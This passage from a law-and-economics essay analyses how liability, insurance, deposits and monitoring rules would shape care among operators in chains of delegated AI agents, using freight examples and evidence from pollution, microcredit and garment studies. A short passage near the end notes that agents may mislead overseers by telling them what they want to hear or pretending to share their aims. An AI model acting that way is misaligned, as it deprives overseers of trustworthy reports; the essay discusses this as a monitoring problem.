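Suppose C has no assets. It has nothing to lose, so it skips care under every rule. Under strict several liability, A and B still owe $30,000 each after a failure. A lapse still adds only $1,500 to the expected bill of whoever lapses, so A and B skip care too. Under strict joint liability, A and B split the whole loss and owe $45,000 each. A lapse then adds 0.05 × $45,000 = $2,250 to that expected bill, so both take care.

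| Rule | Who takes care | Chance of failure | Care plus expected harm | Expected loss left with the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, several | Nobody | 16% | $14,400 | $4,800 |
| Strict, joint | A and B | 6% | $9,400 | $0 |
| Negligence, several or joint | A and B | 6% | $9,400 | $5,400 |

Here, A and B each expect to spend $4,700 under joint liability ($2,000 on care and $2,700 on damages), compared with $4,800 under several liability. They expect to spend less because the chain fails less often.

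Joint liability can't help the victim under a negligence rule, because A and B were careful and owe nothing. The victim can claim only against C, which has no money.

With these numbers, the chain is safer under strict joint liability when C is penniless than when C can pay. If all three can pay, each owes only a third of the loss and none of them takes care. If C can't pay, A and B split the whole loss, which gives each of them a stronger incentive to take care. If care cost less than $1,500, A and B would take it under either strict rule, and if it cost more than $2,250, they would take it under neither. The result also requires that A and B each be able to pay at least $40,000.

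### How insolvency can spread

Joint liability can also do worse than several liability when one party has no money. Kornhauser and Revesz showed this in 1990, using their landfill model with strict liability. This time one firm, Row, has no assets, so it dumps waste until dumping more would save it nothing. The other firm, Column, then decides how much to dump.

Suppose total damage in thousands of dollars is again the square of the total tonnage. Row dumps 12 tonnes, and the waste is certain to leak. Column has $350,000 in assets, and the court can't take the money Column saves by dumping. Column pays in proportion to its own waste under several liability, but owes all the damage under joint liability because Row can't pay. The savings figures below are invented.

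| Column dumps | Column saves | Total damage | Column pays, joint liability | Column's gain | Column pays, several liability | Column's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 tonnes | $640,000 | $400,000 | $350,000 | $290,000 | $160,000 | $480,000 |
| 9 tonnes | $675,000 | $441,000 | $350,000 | $325,000 | $189,000 | $486,000 |
| 12 tonnes | $720,000 | $576,000 | $350,000 | $370,000 | $288,000 | $432,000 |

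Under joint liability, Column loses everything whether it dumps 8 tonnes or 12, so it might as well dump 12. Under several liability, Column can pay its bill, which grows with each extra tonne, so it stops at 9. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect, because Row's insolvency leads Column to behave as if it were insolvent too.

Which rule is better depends on Column's assets:

| Column's assets | Column dumps, joint liability | Column dumps, several liability | Better rule |
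|---|---|---|---|
| Below $234,000 | 12 tonnes | 12 tonnes | No difference |
| $234,000 to $480,000 | 12 tonnes | 9 tonnes | Several |
| Above $480,000 | 8 tonnes | 9 tonnes | Joint |

A rich Column dumps less under joint liability because it has to pay for all the damage it adds, including the part that several liability would assign to Row.

This reversal can't happen in the freight example, because an operator's care there changes how likely the bill is but not how large it is, so a larger bill never weakens the incentive to take care. In the landfill, Column's behaviour changes the size of the bill, and once the bill exceeds Column's assets, Column pays nothing extra for making it larger. A chain of agents would resemble the landfill if the harm grew with how much each agent did, for instance if several agents copied customer records into a shared database that later leaked.

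The domino effect also depends on why companies become insolvent. According to Kornhauser and Revesz, it cannot occur in a model by Watts when one party's chance of insolvency doesn't depend on the other's. If B might go bankrupt because it loses customers, C's inability to pay doesn't change that risk. But if having to pay C's share would bankrupt B, the domino effect is possible.

### What companies did when their liability changed

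*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) studies a change in US law on who pays for an insolvent company. Under the Superfund law, the government can make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, which costs an average of $43 million per site. Some federal appeals courts had also made a parent company pay for an insolvent subsidiary if the parent had controlled it or could have. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court limited this to parents that had run the polluting site themselves.

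The ruling changed little in parts of the country where courts already protected parent companies. Akey and Appel compared plants there with plants in regions where parents gained protection, taking account of each plant's parent and the chemicals it used. Over the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic ground pollution by 5–9% relative to the others. They also made 15–17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes, such as equipment modifications.

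The researchers found no significant change in production or employment, so the extra pollution seems to have come from less care rather than more activity, although Shavell's theory predicts both. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries less able to pay, as we would expect if limited liability caused it.

This evidence applies best to chains in which the richer operator can tell the poorer one what to do, because a parent controls its subsidiary, whereas A may have no control over C. A's position is closer to that of a lender, which has a contract with a company but doesn't run it. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) studied a 2008 court decision that made the creditors of some companies bear the cost of certain pollutants. Loans to the affected companies became more expensive, and those near bankruptcy reduced their pollution. Liability can therefore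 work through a contract, at least when the party that pays can charge more for risky behaviour or refuse to deal.

### Requiring every operator to have insurance

Insurance would let an operator with few assets pay for the harm it causes, but such operators have little reason to buy it. If a company with $30,000 buys cover for a $100,000 loss, 70% of its premium pays for damages it could otherwise have escaped. This is one argument for compulsory insurance, and a European Parliament resolution called for requiring it of certain operators of high-risk AI systems (Faure and Li, 2022).

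Whether insurance makes operators more careful depends on whether the insurer can see how careful they are. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, reducing that chance to 0.9% is worth $100 to them. With $500,000 of cover, it would also reduce a fair premium by $500 if the insurer could observe the extra care. If the insurer can't observe it, the premium stays the same and cover weakens the incentive to take care. In Shavell's 1986 model, fully covered injurers take no care at all when their insurers can't observe it.

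Insurers might use agents' logs to judge how careful their operator is. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) tries to estimate losses for insurance purposes from an agent's recorded behaviour, where it works and what its customers stand to lose. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* recommends mandatory insurance as an alternative to letting AI developers choose and pay their own certifiers. An insurer has more reason than a certifier to be strict, because it loses money when it underestimates a risk.

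However, insurance alone could make the freight chain less safe. Suppose the law requires C to insure its $30,000 share and the insurer can see whether C takes care. A lapse raises C's premium by only $1,500, so C still skips care. A and B no longer cover C's share, so each again owes only $30,000 and skips care as well. The chance of failure rises from 6% to 16%. The victim gets paid, but splitting the penalty three ways weakens each operator's incentive to take care, as it did when all three were solvent. Insurance would work better with a full-harm rule, under which each operator insures the whole $90,000 and a lapse adds $4,500 to its premium.

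Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability can hurt the people it is supposed to protect if it makes insuring them against injury much more expensive without adding enough safety to justify the extra cost.

### Insurers are excluding generative AI

In the United States, insurers are moving away from covering these risks. The Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes standard wording that many insurers use in their policies. Since January 2026, it has offered a clause for general business liability policies that excludes injury and property damage arising from generative AI. Two narrower versions exclude only some types of claim (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

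By April, large insurers including Chubb, Travelers and AIG had filed to use the ISO clauses or their own equivalents. A review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by the middle of the year (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). This is a count of insurers' filings, not of policies that contain an exclusion. In an earlier article, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (2026), Rosanes reported that no state-licensed insurer offered a product that replaced the lost cover.

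The exclusions would matter most if an agent injured someone or damaged property. The $90,000 freight loss is purely financial, so A, B and C would probably need a different kind of policy anyway.

If the law required insurance that nobody would sell, it would in effect ban the activity. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* gives the example of tankers carrying Iranian oil, which couldn't unload at most major ports without insurance. When they lost their cover, Iran's oil exports collapsed. A government that wanted compulsory insurance for agents would have to make sure cover was available, perhaps by requiring only a small amount at first.

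Another option is to require operators to have a minimum amount of assets. A minimum of $90,000 would exclude C, but it would also exclude a careful small company that could easily pay for the average harm its agent caused. Shavell concludes that the best minimum is therefore below the full harm. He also finds that a minimum-asset rule can work better than compulsory insurance when insurers can't observe care, because the rule doesn't weaken qualifying operators' incentive to take care.

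### Giving the agent its own assets

The law could instead tie money to the agent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) compares agents to ships. A ship's owner may live abroad or hide behind several shell companies, so maritime law lets a court seize the ship itself and sell it to pay a claim. The paper suggests that a court could similarly take an agent's operating money or have its software "arrested".

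The comparison to a ship is imperfect because a ship is expensive and hard to replace, while copying an agent's software costs almost nothing. Seizing the software may therefore cost its owner little, so the main thing a court can take is the agent's money. If the agent has none, it is as judgment-proof as C.

*How to Count AIs* proposes the A-corp, a new kind of company that people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and a public register would name its owners. This would make it much easier for a victim to work out whom to sue. But the proposal favours limited liability, so an owner would normally lose no more than they had invested in the A-corp.

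Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, who wrote the proposal, argue that existing law makes owners liable in many cases where they could have prevented the harm, and that making owners pay for harm they couldn't have prevented deters nothing. The second argument leaves out the owner's decision to run the agent at all. An owner who can't monitor an agent can still decide not to give it a dangerous job, and is more likely to give it that job if the loss is capped at $1,000. Akey and Appel's results also suggest that owners would spend less on safety. An A-corp would need a minimum amount of money or insurance, or owners who can be made to pay more than they invested. Arbel and colleagues are open to expanding owners' liability if experience shows it is needed.

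*The Agent Economy* (2026) recommends starting with liability for the person or company behind each agent and moving gradually towards insurance and deposits. It lists the tight control that owners will keep over their agents as a drawback of the initial arrangement. But tighter control is one of the main benefits of liability while agents still make expensive mistakes.

### How large does a deposit have to be?

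A deposit avoids the problem of collecting money after a failure, because the operator hands it over before the agent starts work. On blockchains, people call the deposit a "stake" and taking it away "slashing".

Suppose an operator saves g by skipping care. It loses its deposit D with probability d if it skips care and with probability f if it doesn't. The deposit makes care worthwhile if:

(d − f) × D > g

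In the freight example, suppose B's deposit is the only penalty it faces, B loses it whenever the chain fails, and the other operators are careful. Then d is 6%, f is 1% and g is $2,000, so the deposit has to be more than $40,000. It has to be that large largely because failures are rare even when B is careless.

If somebody can detect the lapse itself, the deposit can be much smaller. Hua and colleagues built a system for this. A company promises, for example, that its email agent will write only to approved addresses, and puts money in an account that a blockchain program controls. Software keeps a record of the agent's actions that nobody can alter unnoticed. A user who thinks the agent broke the promise files a claim and puts down a bond, which the user loses if the claim fails. An independent verifier then checks the record. If the company doesn't produce the record within three days,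 the user wins, so the company has a reason to keep good records.

Across three sets of test tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. When the agents had to record permissions and important actions more clearly, the detection rate rose to 79.8%. The false-positive rate was about 7% in both cases. If those detection rates applied to B's lapses, a deposit of about $3,500 would be enough with the original records, and about $2,800 with the clearer ones.

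Those figures are optimistic for a real chain. Users would have to notice a violation before they could make a claim, and skipping tests doesn't necessarily break a rule that a program can check. The system also doesn't cover agents that lack the recording software. If B's agent passes work to C's agent and C hasn't installed the software, C's part of the job is missing from the record.

### When a larger deposit doesn't help

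An operator that can abandon its agent's identity and return under a new one has less reason to protect its reputation. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model an agent that can either work honestly or cheat once by taking some of the money its clients have entrusted to it, then start again with a damaged or new identity. The agent cheats if that money is worth more than the future business and deposit it would lose plus the cost of restarting.

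A good reputation can make cheating more tempting because it persuades clients to trust an agent with more money. Suppose an agent holds $50,000 of a client's money and could take all of it. Its reputation will bring in $20,000 more profit than a new identity would, and creating a new identity costs $1,000. The agent must therefore put down a deposit of at least $29,000 to make honesty worthwhile. If clients later trust it with $150,000, the same deposit is too small unless its expected future profits have also risen by $100,000.

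A larger deposit also ties up money the operator could use elsewhere, which makes honest work less profitable and gives the operator less to lose by cheating. Gatta and colleagues also point out that it can change how much effort an honest agent puts into its work. One way to avoid these problems is to prevent operators from escaping penalties under a new identity. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a system in which agents post deposits but each agent also has an identified human owner, who bears the sanctions.

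### When many agents fail at once

A deposit large enough for one failure may be too small for several. In Hua and colleagues' system, a company can start with enough money for a single payout, and later claims wait until it adds more. That would be a serious problem if a faulty model update made the same agent fail in a hundred chains on the same day.

Zhang, Cho and Marmolejo-Cossío (2026), in *Collateral Architecture and Correlated Slashing in Liquid Restaking*, analyse this for blockchain services, where one deposit sometimes backs several commitments. They measure risk by the variance of total claims, meaning how widely the claims spread around their average. If every commitment has the same chance p of failure, the variance is:

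α² p(1 − p) G² [ρ + (1 − ρ)H]

Here α is the fraction of the deposit lost in a failure, and G is the total amount pledged across all commitments. H measures how concentrated the pledges are (1 for a single commitment and 1/3 for three equal ones), and ρ is the correlation between failures.

Suppose an operator has a $90,000 deposit and works in three chains. It could pledge $30,000 to each chain or pledge the same $90,000 to all three. This is the resulting variance, compared with pledging $90,000 to a single chain:

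| Correlation between failures | $30,000 pledged to each chain | The same $90,000 pledged to all three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.33 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 6 |
| 1 (all fail together) | 1 | 9 |

Splitting the deposit reduces risk unless all the chains fail together. Reusing it always increases risk, and if all three chains fail, the victims have $270,000 of claims on a $90,000 deposit. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, when failures were most strongly linked, allowing more reuse multiplied depositors' rewards by 2.47 and the average loss in the worst 1% of cases by 3.77.

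These simulations used artificial data and no AI agents, so the exact figures don't apply to chains of agents. But agents that run on the same model share its weaknesses, so their failures are likely to be correlated. Reusing a deposit also weakens deterrence, because an operator that expects to lose the whole deposit in one chain has nothing more to lose by being careless in the others. EigenLayer, a blockchain service that Zhang and colleagues discuss, has changed its rules so that two services can't claim the same part of a deposit. Delegation chains would need a similar rule and a public record of what each deposit already backs.

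## Do shared penalties make the parties monitor each other?

Joint liability makes A and B pay C's share of a loss when C can't, so both gain if somebody catches C's lapses. But they might still not check C's work, because each would rather leave the job to the other, and a victim's lawyers may be able to use an inspection's findings against the company that carried it out.

### What an inspection of C is worth

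Suppose C has no money and fails to take care, and either A or B can inspect C's work and correct the lapse for $1,800 per job. The lapse adds 5 percentage points to the chance of failure. Under strict joint liability, A and B each owe $45,000 after a failure, so correcting the lapse saves each of them an expected 0.05 × $45,000 = $2,250. Either operator gains $450 even if it pays for the inspection alone. Under several liability in equal thirds, each owes $30,000 and would save only $1,500, so neither inspects. The inspection is worth its cost to society under both rules because it prevents $4,500 of expected harm.

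Joint liability has this effect only because C has no money. If C could pay and the others could easily recover C's share from it, A and B would each end up owing $30,000 under either rule, and neither would inspect.

Even when inspecting pays, A would rather B did it. A gains $2,250 if B inspects and $450 if A does. The two inspections are substitutes, so each operator may wait for the other. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each inspects 20% of jobs and nobody inspects the other 64%:

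| Who inspects C | Chance of failure if A and B take care |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 6% |
| A and B each inspect 20% of jobs | 4.2% |
| One of them inspects every job | 1% |

A and B could agree to pay $900 each, and each would be $1,350 better off. But A may not know that C exists. Adding operators also weakens the incentive to inspect. If a fourth operator could also pay a share of the loss, it, A and B would each save only $1,500 from an inspection, and none would pay for one alone.

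The law could avoid the waiting by making one operator responsible for inspecting. Kolt (2025) explains in *Governing AI Agents* that, under the US common law of agency, an agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. Those rules cover people and organisations, so a court would have to apply them to the operators. B would then be responsible to A for C, because B's agent hired C's.

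Negligence law could also lead B to inspect C. A company can be negligent if it fails to supervise those who act for it, and Gabison and Xian expect this to be the more likely claim when one AI agent picks another. If B had a duty to inspect C and ignored it, B could owe the whole $90,000 after a failure. Its expected bill would be 6% of that, or $5,400, so it would spend the $1,800 to inspect C. Without such a duty, A and B owe nothing under negligence as long as their own work is careful, so they have no financial reason to check C's.

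### When monitoring produces evidence against the monitor

Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, identified a different problem, which is that monitoring can increase the monitor's own liability. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, illustrate it with a company that is strictly liable for its employees' wrongdoing. Monitoring deters some employees, but it also makes the authorities more likely to find out about the rest. With a fine of $50,000 per detected wrong, their example works out like this:

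| | Wrongs committed | Chance of detecting each | Expected fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 5 | 1/5 | $50,000 |
| Monitoring | 3 | 1/2 | $75,000 |

Monitoring prevents two wrongs but adds $25,000 to the company's fines, on top of the cost of the monitoring itself. Raising the fine doesn't help. At $100,000 per wrong, monitoring would add $50,000 in fines.

Companies have reason to worry about this. When the US government investigated the investment firm Princeton Newport, it used the firm's own trading records and its recordings of traders' phone calls.

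If monitoring deters more people, it can reduce a company's fines, but the company may still monitor too little. Suppose monitoring cuts the number of wrongs from five to two and raises the chance of detecting each one from 1/5 to 1/3. Each wrong does $10,000 of harm, and the fine is set at $30,000 so that a company that monitors pays, on average, for the harm it causes. Monitoring then lowers expected fines from $30,000 to $20,000, so the company will spend at most $10,000 on it, even though monitoring prevents $30,000 of harm. A $90,000 fine would correct this, but a company that monitored would then pay three times the harm it caused and might give up useful business.

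Credibility is also a problem. In the first example, suppose employees believe the company is monitoring them, so only three break the law. If the company secretly doesn't monitor, it expects to pay 3 × 1/5 × $50,000 = $30,000, compared with $75,000 if it does. Employees can work this out, so they may ignore the threat of monitoring. An operator that promises to spot-check its subcontractors' agents has the same incentive to skip the checks if the subcontractors can't see them.

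How much of this applies to a delegation chain depends on whether the harm is obvious. A buyer whose freight doesn't arrive will complain whether or not A inspected C, so inspecting doesn't make a claim more likely. Arlen and Kraakman count measures like this as prevention, and they think strict liability usually encourages prevention better than a legal duty does. But customers may never learn that their records leaked unless somebody in the chain checks the logs, so an operator that is strictly liable for the leak may prefer not to look.

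### Lower penalties for those who monitor and report

As a remedy, Arlen and Kraakman propose a high default penalty that is reduced for a company that monitors properly and reports what it finds. The reduced penalty is the harm divided by the chance of detection when the company monitors, and the default penalty can be the harm divided by the chance of detection when it doesn't.

Suppose again that each wrong does $10,000 of harm, and take the first example, with five wrongs without monitoring and three with it. The reduced fine is $10,000 ÷ 1/2 = $20,000 and the default fine is $10,000 ÷ 1/5 = $50,000. The company expects to pay $50,000 in fines if it doesn't monitor and $30,000 if it does. It will therefore spend up to $20,000 on monitoring, which equals the harm that monitoring prevents.

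Getting the company to report is harder, because by then it knows a wrong has happened. Reporting costs it $20,000 for certain. If the authorities have a one-in-five chance of finding out on their own, staying silent costs it an expected $10,000. The fine for silence would have to exceed $100,000 to make reporting worthwhile.

Such large penalties create two difficulties. A court that demanded too much monitoring could push the company into spending far more on it than it was worth. And a $100,000 fine won't deter a company that has only $30,000. Arlen and Kraakman cite Mark Cohen's finding that 35.7% of organisations convicted of US federal crimes between 1984 and 1990 couldn't afford to compensate for the harm they had done. As one solution, they suggest that the government check companies' monitoring before anything goes wrong and fine those that fall short.

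By the end of 1996, at least 18 US states had let companies keep their environmental audits out of court. Arlen and Kraakman think this privilege is worse than lowering the fine, because it also keeps the evidence from being used against the employees who broke the law.

Their proposal concerns penalties for misconduct and would need adjusting for ordinary damages. If a court reduced the damages A owed because A had monitored C, the victim could be left without full compensation. The discount should therefore come out of a fine that A pays on top of compensation, or the other operators should make up the difference.

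### Keeping quiet together

A shared penalty can also give everyone in a chain the same reason to hide a failure. Suppose A discovers that C's agent leaked customer records and did $90,000 of harm. The customers have a 20% chance of finding out on their own. C has no money, so under joint liability A and B would each owe $45,000 if A told the customers, but each expects to pay only $9,000 if both keep quiet. If C alone were liable, A could report the leak without paying anything.

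A discount for the first operator to report would break up this arrangement. If the first to report owed $5,000 and the other owed $85,000, A and B would each do better by reporting than by keeping quiet. Each would also have to worry that the other would report first. The customers would still receive the full $90,000 if the slower operator could pay its share.

The discount shouldn't become a reward, because Arlen and Kraakman warn that a company paid for reporting its own employees might encourage them to break the law, then collect both the profit and the payment. They are also wary of relying on outside monitors, since a company can secretly arrange for the monitor it hired to look less closely or hide what it found.

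### Loan groups in the Philippines

The best direct test of whether joint liability makes people monitor each other comes from microcredit, the lending of very small sums to poor people. Many lenders make borrowers guarantee each other's loans, hoping they will choose reliable partners and monitor them. In *Group versus individual liability*, Giné and Karlan (2014) tested this in two randomised trials with the Green Bank of Caraga in the Philippines.

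The bank lent to women with small businesses, who met every week in local centres to make their payments. Each centre was divided into groups of five. If one woman didn't pay, the other four owed the money, and if they didn't pay either, the whole centre owed it. Between August 2004 and May 2005, the bank removed this liability from 80 randomly chosen centres out of 169 on the island of Leyte. It kept the weekly meetings and the other loan terms, although group savings moved into individual accounts.

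These are the results for women who were already borrowing when the trial began:

| Measure | Average | Change without group liability | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly payments missed | 7.5% | +0.5 points | about 2.7 points |
| Share of the balance overdue when the loan was due | 0.2% | −0.1 points | 0.2 points |
| Loans with anything overdue 30 days later | 3.1% | +1.1 points | 2.2 points |

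(The article's text gives the last change as a fall, but its table of results shows a rise.)

The amount of money overdue hardly changed. The effect on the number of late loans is less certain, because a rise of up to 3.3 percentage points would fit the data, which would be large compared with an average of 3.1%.

Group liability did affect how much the women knew about each other. In November 2005, Giné and Karlan asked them how many payments other members had missed in the past three months. The average error among newer members was about 0.65 payments, and it was 0.26 higher in centres without group liability. Newer members in those centres were also about 6 percentage points less likely to predict correctly who would miss a payment in the next three months. The differences were smaller among women who had been members longer.

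The women monitored each other less when they stopped being liable for each other, yet they repaid about as well. This may be because they still paid in front of their neighbours every week and cared about their reputations. The bank may also have taken on more of the enforcement. Members of the converted centres reported that other borrowers were less likely to force someone out and that the loan officer was more likely to do so. But officers didn't spend measurably more time on those centres.

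Although the average does not show it, women with weak ties to the rest of their centre were more likely to fall behind after the bank removed group liability. Formal liability may therefore matter most where social pressure is weak.

Joint liability also affected whom people invited. Existing members knew the newcomers better in centres without group liability, though you might expect borrowers who guarantee each other's loans to bring in people they know well. Giné and Karlan suggest that people don't want to invite a friend they might later have to punish. Centres without group liability also grew larger, by about three borrowers on an average of 15, and were 13.7 percentage points less likely to close.

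In the second trial, the bank was expanding into new areas and randomly assigned 124 villages to group liability, individual liability, or group liability for the first loan only. Again, repayment didn't differ significantly. But loan officers spent about 90 minutes more per week collecting repayments in centres with individual liability than in those with group liability, which suggests that group liability saved the bank some work. The bank opened centres in only 68 of the villages, and some officers were reluctant to lend without guarantors, so the centres that opened may not be fully comparable.

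### Other loan studies, and groups that default together

*The Impacts of Microfinance* (Attanasio, Augsburg and colleagues, 2015) compared villages in rural Mongolia that were offered group loans, individual loans or neither. Group loans increased women's entrepreneurship and household food consumption but not household income. Individual loans had no significant effect on poverty. Their 2011 working paper, *Group Lending or Individual Lending*, found that the likelihood of owning a business rose by 10% more in the group-loan villages than in the villages without loans.

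As in the Philippines, repayment didn't differ between group and individual loans. However, the individual borrowers had to put up collateral and paid at a bank branch, so the two groups differed in more than liability. Collateral could have kept individual borrowers paying, which would hide any improvement in repayment from group borrowers monitoring each other.

Carpena, Cole and colleagues (2015), in *Liability Structure in Small-Scale Finance*, studied an Indian lender that switched from individual to joint liability. Its borrowers missed fewer payments after the switch. Giné and Karlan point out that the lender also changed its interest rate, instalment size and payment method, any of which could explain the improvement.

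Joint liability can also make a whole group default at once. If the lender will cut off every member unless the whole group pays, a borrower who can afford their own loan but not their partners' loans has little reason to repay. Giné and colleagues found signs of this in 2011, after a Muslim organisation told Muslim borrowers to stop repaying. Borrowers with several loans tended to default on the ones they shared with more Muslims, where they would have had to cover more missed payments. In 80% of loan groups, either everybody repaid or nobody did, compared with only 20% of neighbourhoods. This suggests that shared liability was responsible and not just pressure from neighbours.

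Another way for lenders to use what borrowers know about each other is to ask them. In a model by Rai and Sjostrom that Giné and Karlan describe, the lender asks borrowers whether a partner who defaulted could have paid, and punishes only the defaulters who could have. This does better than group or individual liability alone, though it is unclear whether loan officers do it in practice. The equivalent in a delegation chain would be to ask B what went wrong at C without penalizing B for the answer.

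### Garment makers and their contractors

The US garment industry is closer to a delegation chain than microcredit is. Microcredit borrowers are neighbours with similar amounts of money, whereas clothing brands and manufacturers hire contractors to sew their clothes, and many of these contractors are small companies with few assets. A law against moving goods made in violation of wage rules let the US Department of Labor stop shipments of clothes when a contractor had paid its workers less than the minimum wage. The manufacturer then bore a loss for its contractor's violation. The department used this power to get manufacturers to sign agreements to monitor their contractors.

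Delay was expensive for manufacturers. From the early 1990s, a growing number of shops kept less stock and expected frequent deliveries, a practice Weil calls lean retailing in *Lean Retailing and Supply Chain Restructuring*. A manufacturer could lose a sale if a shipment was held back for even a short time.

Weil (2004), in *Improving Labor Standards in the Apparel Industry*, compared randomly sampled contractors under different kinds of monitoring. Strict monitoring was associated with fewer contractors breaking the minimum-wage law, and with less frequent and less serious violations. Weil and Mallo (2007), in *Regulating Labour Standards via Supply Chains*, examined the monitoring system over time and in two separate markets, and again found substantially fewer violations.

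Nobody assigned the monitoring at random, though. Manufacturers that monitored strictly may have chosen better contractors to begin with, or contractors that already obeyed the law may have been more willing to accept inspections. Either would mean that the inspections themselves had less effect, but this selection would still be useful, since a shared penalty should also encourage the choice of better subcontractors.

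Monitoring without a serious penalty has a poor record. Jill Esbenshade reviewed about a decade of research on companies' codes of conduct and factory monitoring, and concluded that violations of basic labour rights remained the norm in the clothing industry. Under the US scheme, by contrast, the government could impose an immediate loss on the manufacturer, which the manufacturer could avoid by doing something specific. The scheme was therefore closer to Arlen and Kraakman's remedy than to plain joint liability.

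### Does this carry over to software?

Software tests can be cheap to repeat, which is a large advantage over inspecting sewing shops. Suppose a program that checks C's tariff codes costs $90,000 to write and $20 to run on each job. If A handles 50 such jobs, each inspection costs it $1,820. If it handles 100, each costs $920, which is less than the $1,500 that A saves under equal thirds, so A would inspect C even without joint liability. Cheap tests therefore make the choice between the two rules less important for monitoring, although A and B would each still prefer that the other wrote the program.

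Once the program is written, other chains that use C could use it too. An insurer or a trade association could pay for it and share the results, so the parties would not be left waiting for one another to act.

This works for tariff codes because there is a right answer to check against. When an agent reports finding no problem, it is much harder to tell whether it searched thoroughly. Gabison and Xian also list behaviour that can mislead an overseer, including telling the overseer what it wants to hear and pretending to share its aims. Kolt doubts that methods of monitoring people will work well on agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.

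An operator in a chain also has the disadvantage of seeing only the other company's output. Signed reports passed up the chain may help, but a report that B checked C's work doesn't establish how thoroughly B checked it.

Arlen's problem could also be more serious for software, because automatic checks create records automatically. If a company logs every warning about a subcontractor and ignores one, the log is evidence against it, and the company can avoid that by switching off the log. A rule that a company loses any claim for which it can't produce records would remove the advantage of switching it off. The deposit system that gives operators three days to produce their records works this way.

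The loan studies are a poor guide to how operators would behave towards each other. In the new areas of the Philippine study, borrowers had known 69% of their fellow members since childhood and knew the way to 94% of their houses. Operators whose agents find each other through Agent Cards may never have spoken. de Quidt, Fetzer and Ghatak (2016) argue that joint liability works best when social ties are moderately strong. Individual liability is better when ties are weak, and borrowers with strong ties may help each other without any formal obligation.

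The garment scheme seems a better model for strangers, because it relied on a manufacturer's power over a contractor that wanted the manufacturer's business. A platform that suspended A's agent until A showed it had checked its subcontractors would put A in a position similar to the manufacturer's. A would have a reason to inspect them immediately, whereas a damages award might come years after the failure, if the victim sued at all.

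## Do shared penalties discourage useful delegation or change how chains are built?

A, B and C can also refuse the freight job. A penalty that makes operators careful does little good if it deters useful chains, or if operators avoid it by moving the risky work to a company with no money to pay it.

### Too much care and too little activity

Over-deterrence can make people take too much care, as with the $5,000 precaution that prevents only $4,500 of harm, or do too little of an activity. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) distinguishes how carefully people do something from how much of it they do, which Shavell called their activity level.

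One of his examples is a taxi business. Under negligence, careful taxi drivers owe nothing to the pedestrians they hit, so fares don't include the cost of accidents and people take too many rides. Under strict liability, drivers raise their fares to cover the damages they expect to pay, and passengers give up rides that aren't worth the higher fare.

Suppose a freight job brings each operator $2,500 before it pays for care and damages, or $7,500 in total. When all three are careful, care and expected harm come to $6,900, so the chain is worth $600 per job. A chain like this is worth running whenever each operator earns more than $2,300, a third of $6,900. The legal rules produce different thresholds:

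| Rule | Least each operator must earn to take the job | Does the chain form at $2,500? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $2,000 | Yes |
| Marginal-harm rule | $2,000 | Yes |
| Strict liability, equal shares | $4,800 | No |
| The same, if contracts can guarantee care | $2,300 | Yes |
| Full-harm rule | $2,900 | No |
| Full-harm rule with a $600 refund | $2,300 | Yes |

Under the full-harm rule, each of the three operators pays for the whole loss, so they all take care. Each then spends $2,000 on care and expects to pay $900 in damages. Because the operators split the revenue but each pays for the full harm, each loses $400 per job, and the chain never forms.

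Strict liability in equal shares fails because of free riding. When all three skip care, each has an expected bill of $4,800 and would lose $2,300 on the job. If they could hold each other to taking care, each would make $200. So free riding can prevent a useful chain from forming, as well as make a chain dangerous.

Negligence has the opposite fault of allowing chains that cost society more than they bring in. If each operator earned only $2,200, the chain would cost society $300 more per job than it brought in, but each careful operator would still make a $200 profit and owe nothing. The marginal-harm rule, as applied here, has the same effect because nobody pays for the 1% risk that remains when everyone is careful.

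Shavell shows that a court using negligence should usually demand more care than would otherwise be best, because the extra expense discourages activity. This remedy is crude, since another $250 of pointless checks per operator would stop the chain whose operators earn $2,200 each, but would waste $750 per job in every chain that carried on.

The activity problem is smaller when the victims are customers who know the risks. In Shavell's restaurant example, people who know how likely each restaurant is to give them food poisoning weigh that risk along with the price of a meal. If they know only the average risk, a cleaner restaurant can't charge more, and without liability it has no reason to be clean. A customer whose agent hires other agents usually knows only the average risk, since they may not even know who did the work.

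### What a regulator must know to set the refund

A fixed refund of $600 per job turns each operator's $400 loss under the full-harm rule into a $200 profit. The three profits add up to $600, which is what the chain is worth. If a careful chain of n operators fails with probability p and a failure does harm h, the right refund for each operator is:

p × h × (n − 1) / n

With three operators, this is 0.01 × $90,000 × 2/3 = $600. The regulator needs to know the failure rate of careful chains, the average harm, the number of operators and the number of jobs, but not what care costs or what the operators earn.

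The failure rate is the hardest of these to get right. If the regulator thought careful chains failed 0.5% of the time, it would set the refund at $300 and the chain still wouldn't form. If it thought they failed 2% of the time, it would set the refund at $1,200. Operators would then accept jobs that earned each of them as little as $1,700, less than the cost of care.

Because failures are rare, estimating their rate reliably takes a lot of data. Suppose ten of 1,000 jobs by careful chains failed. The true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%, so the right refund could be from about $290 to $1,100. By the time the regulator had more data, the operators might have switched to new models with a different failure rate.
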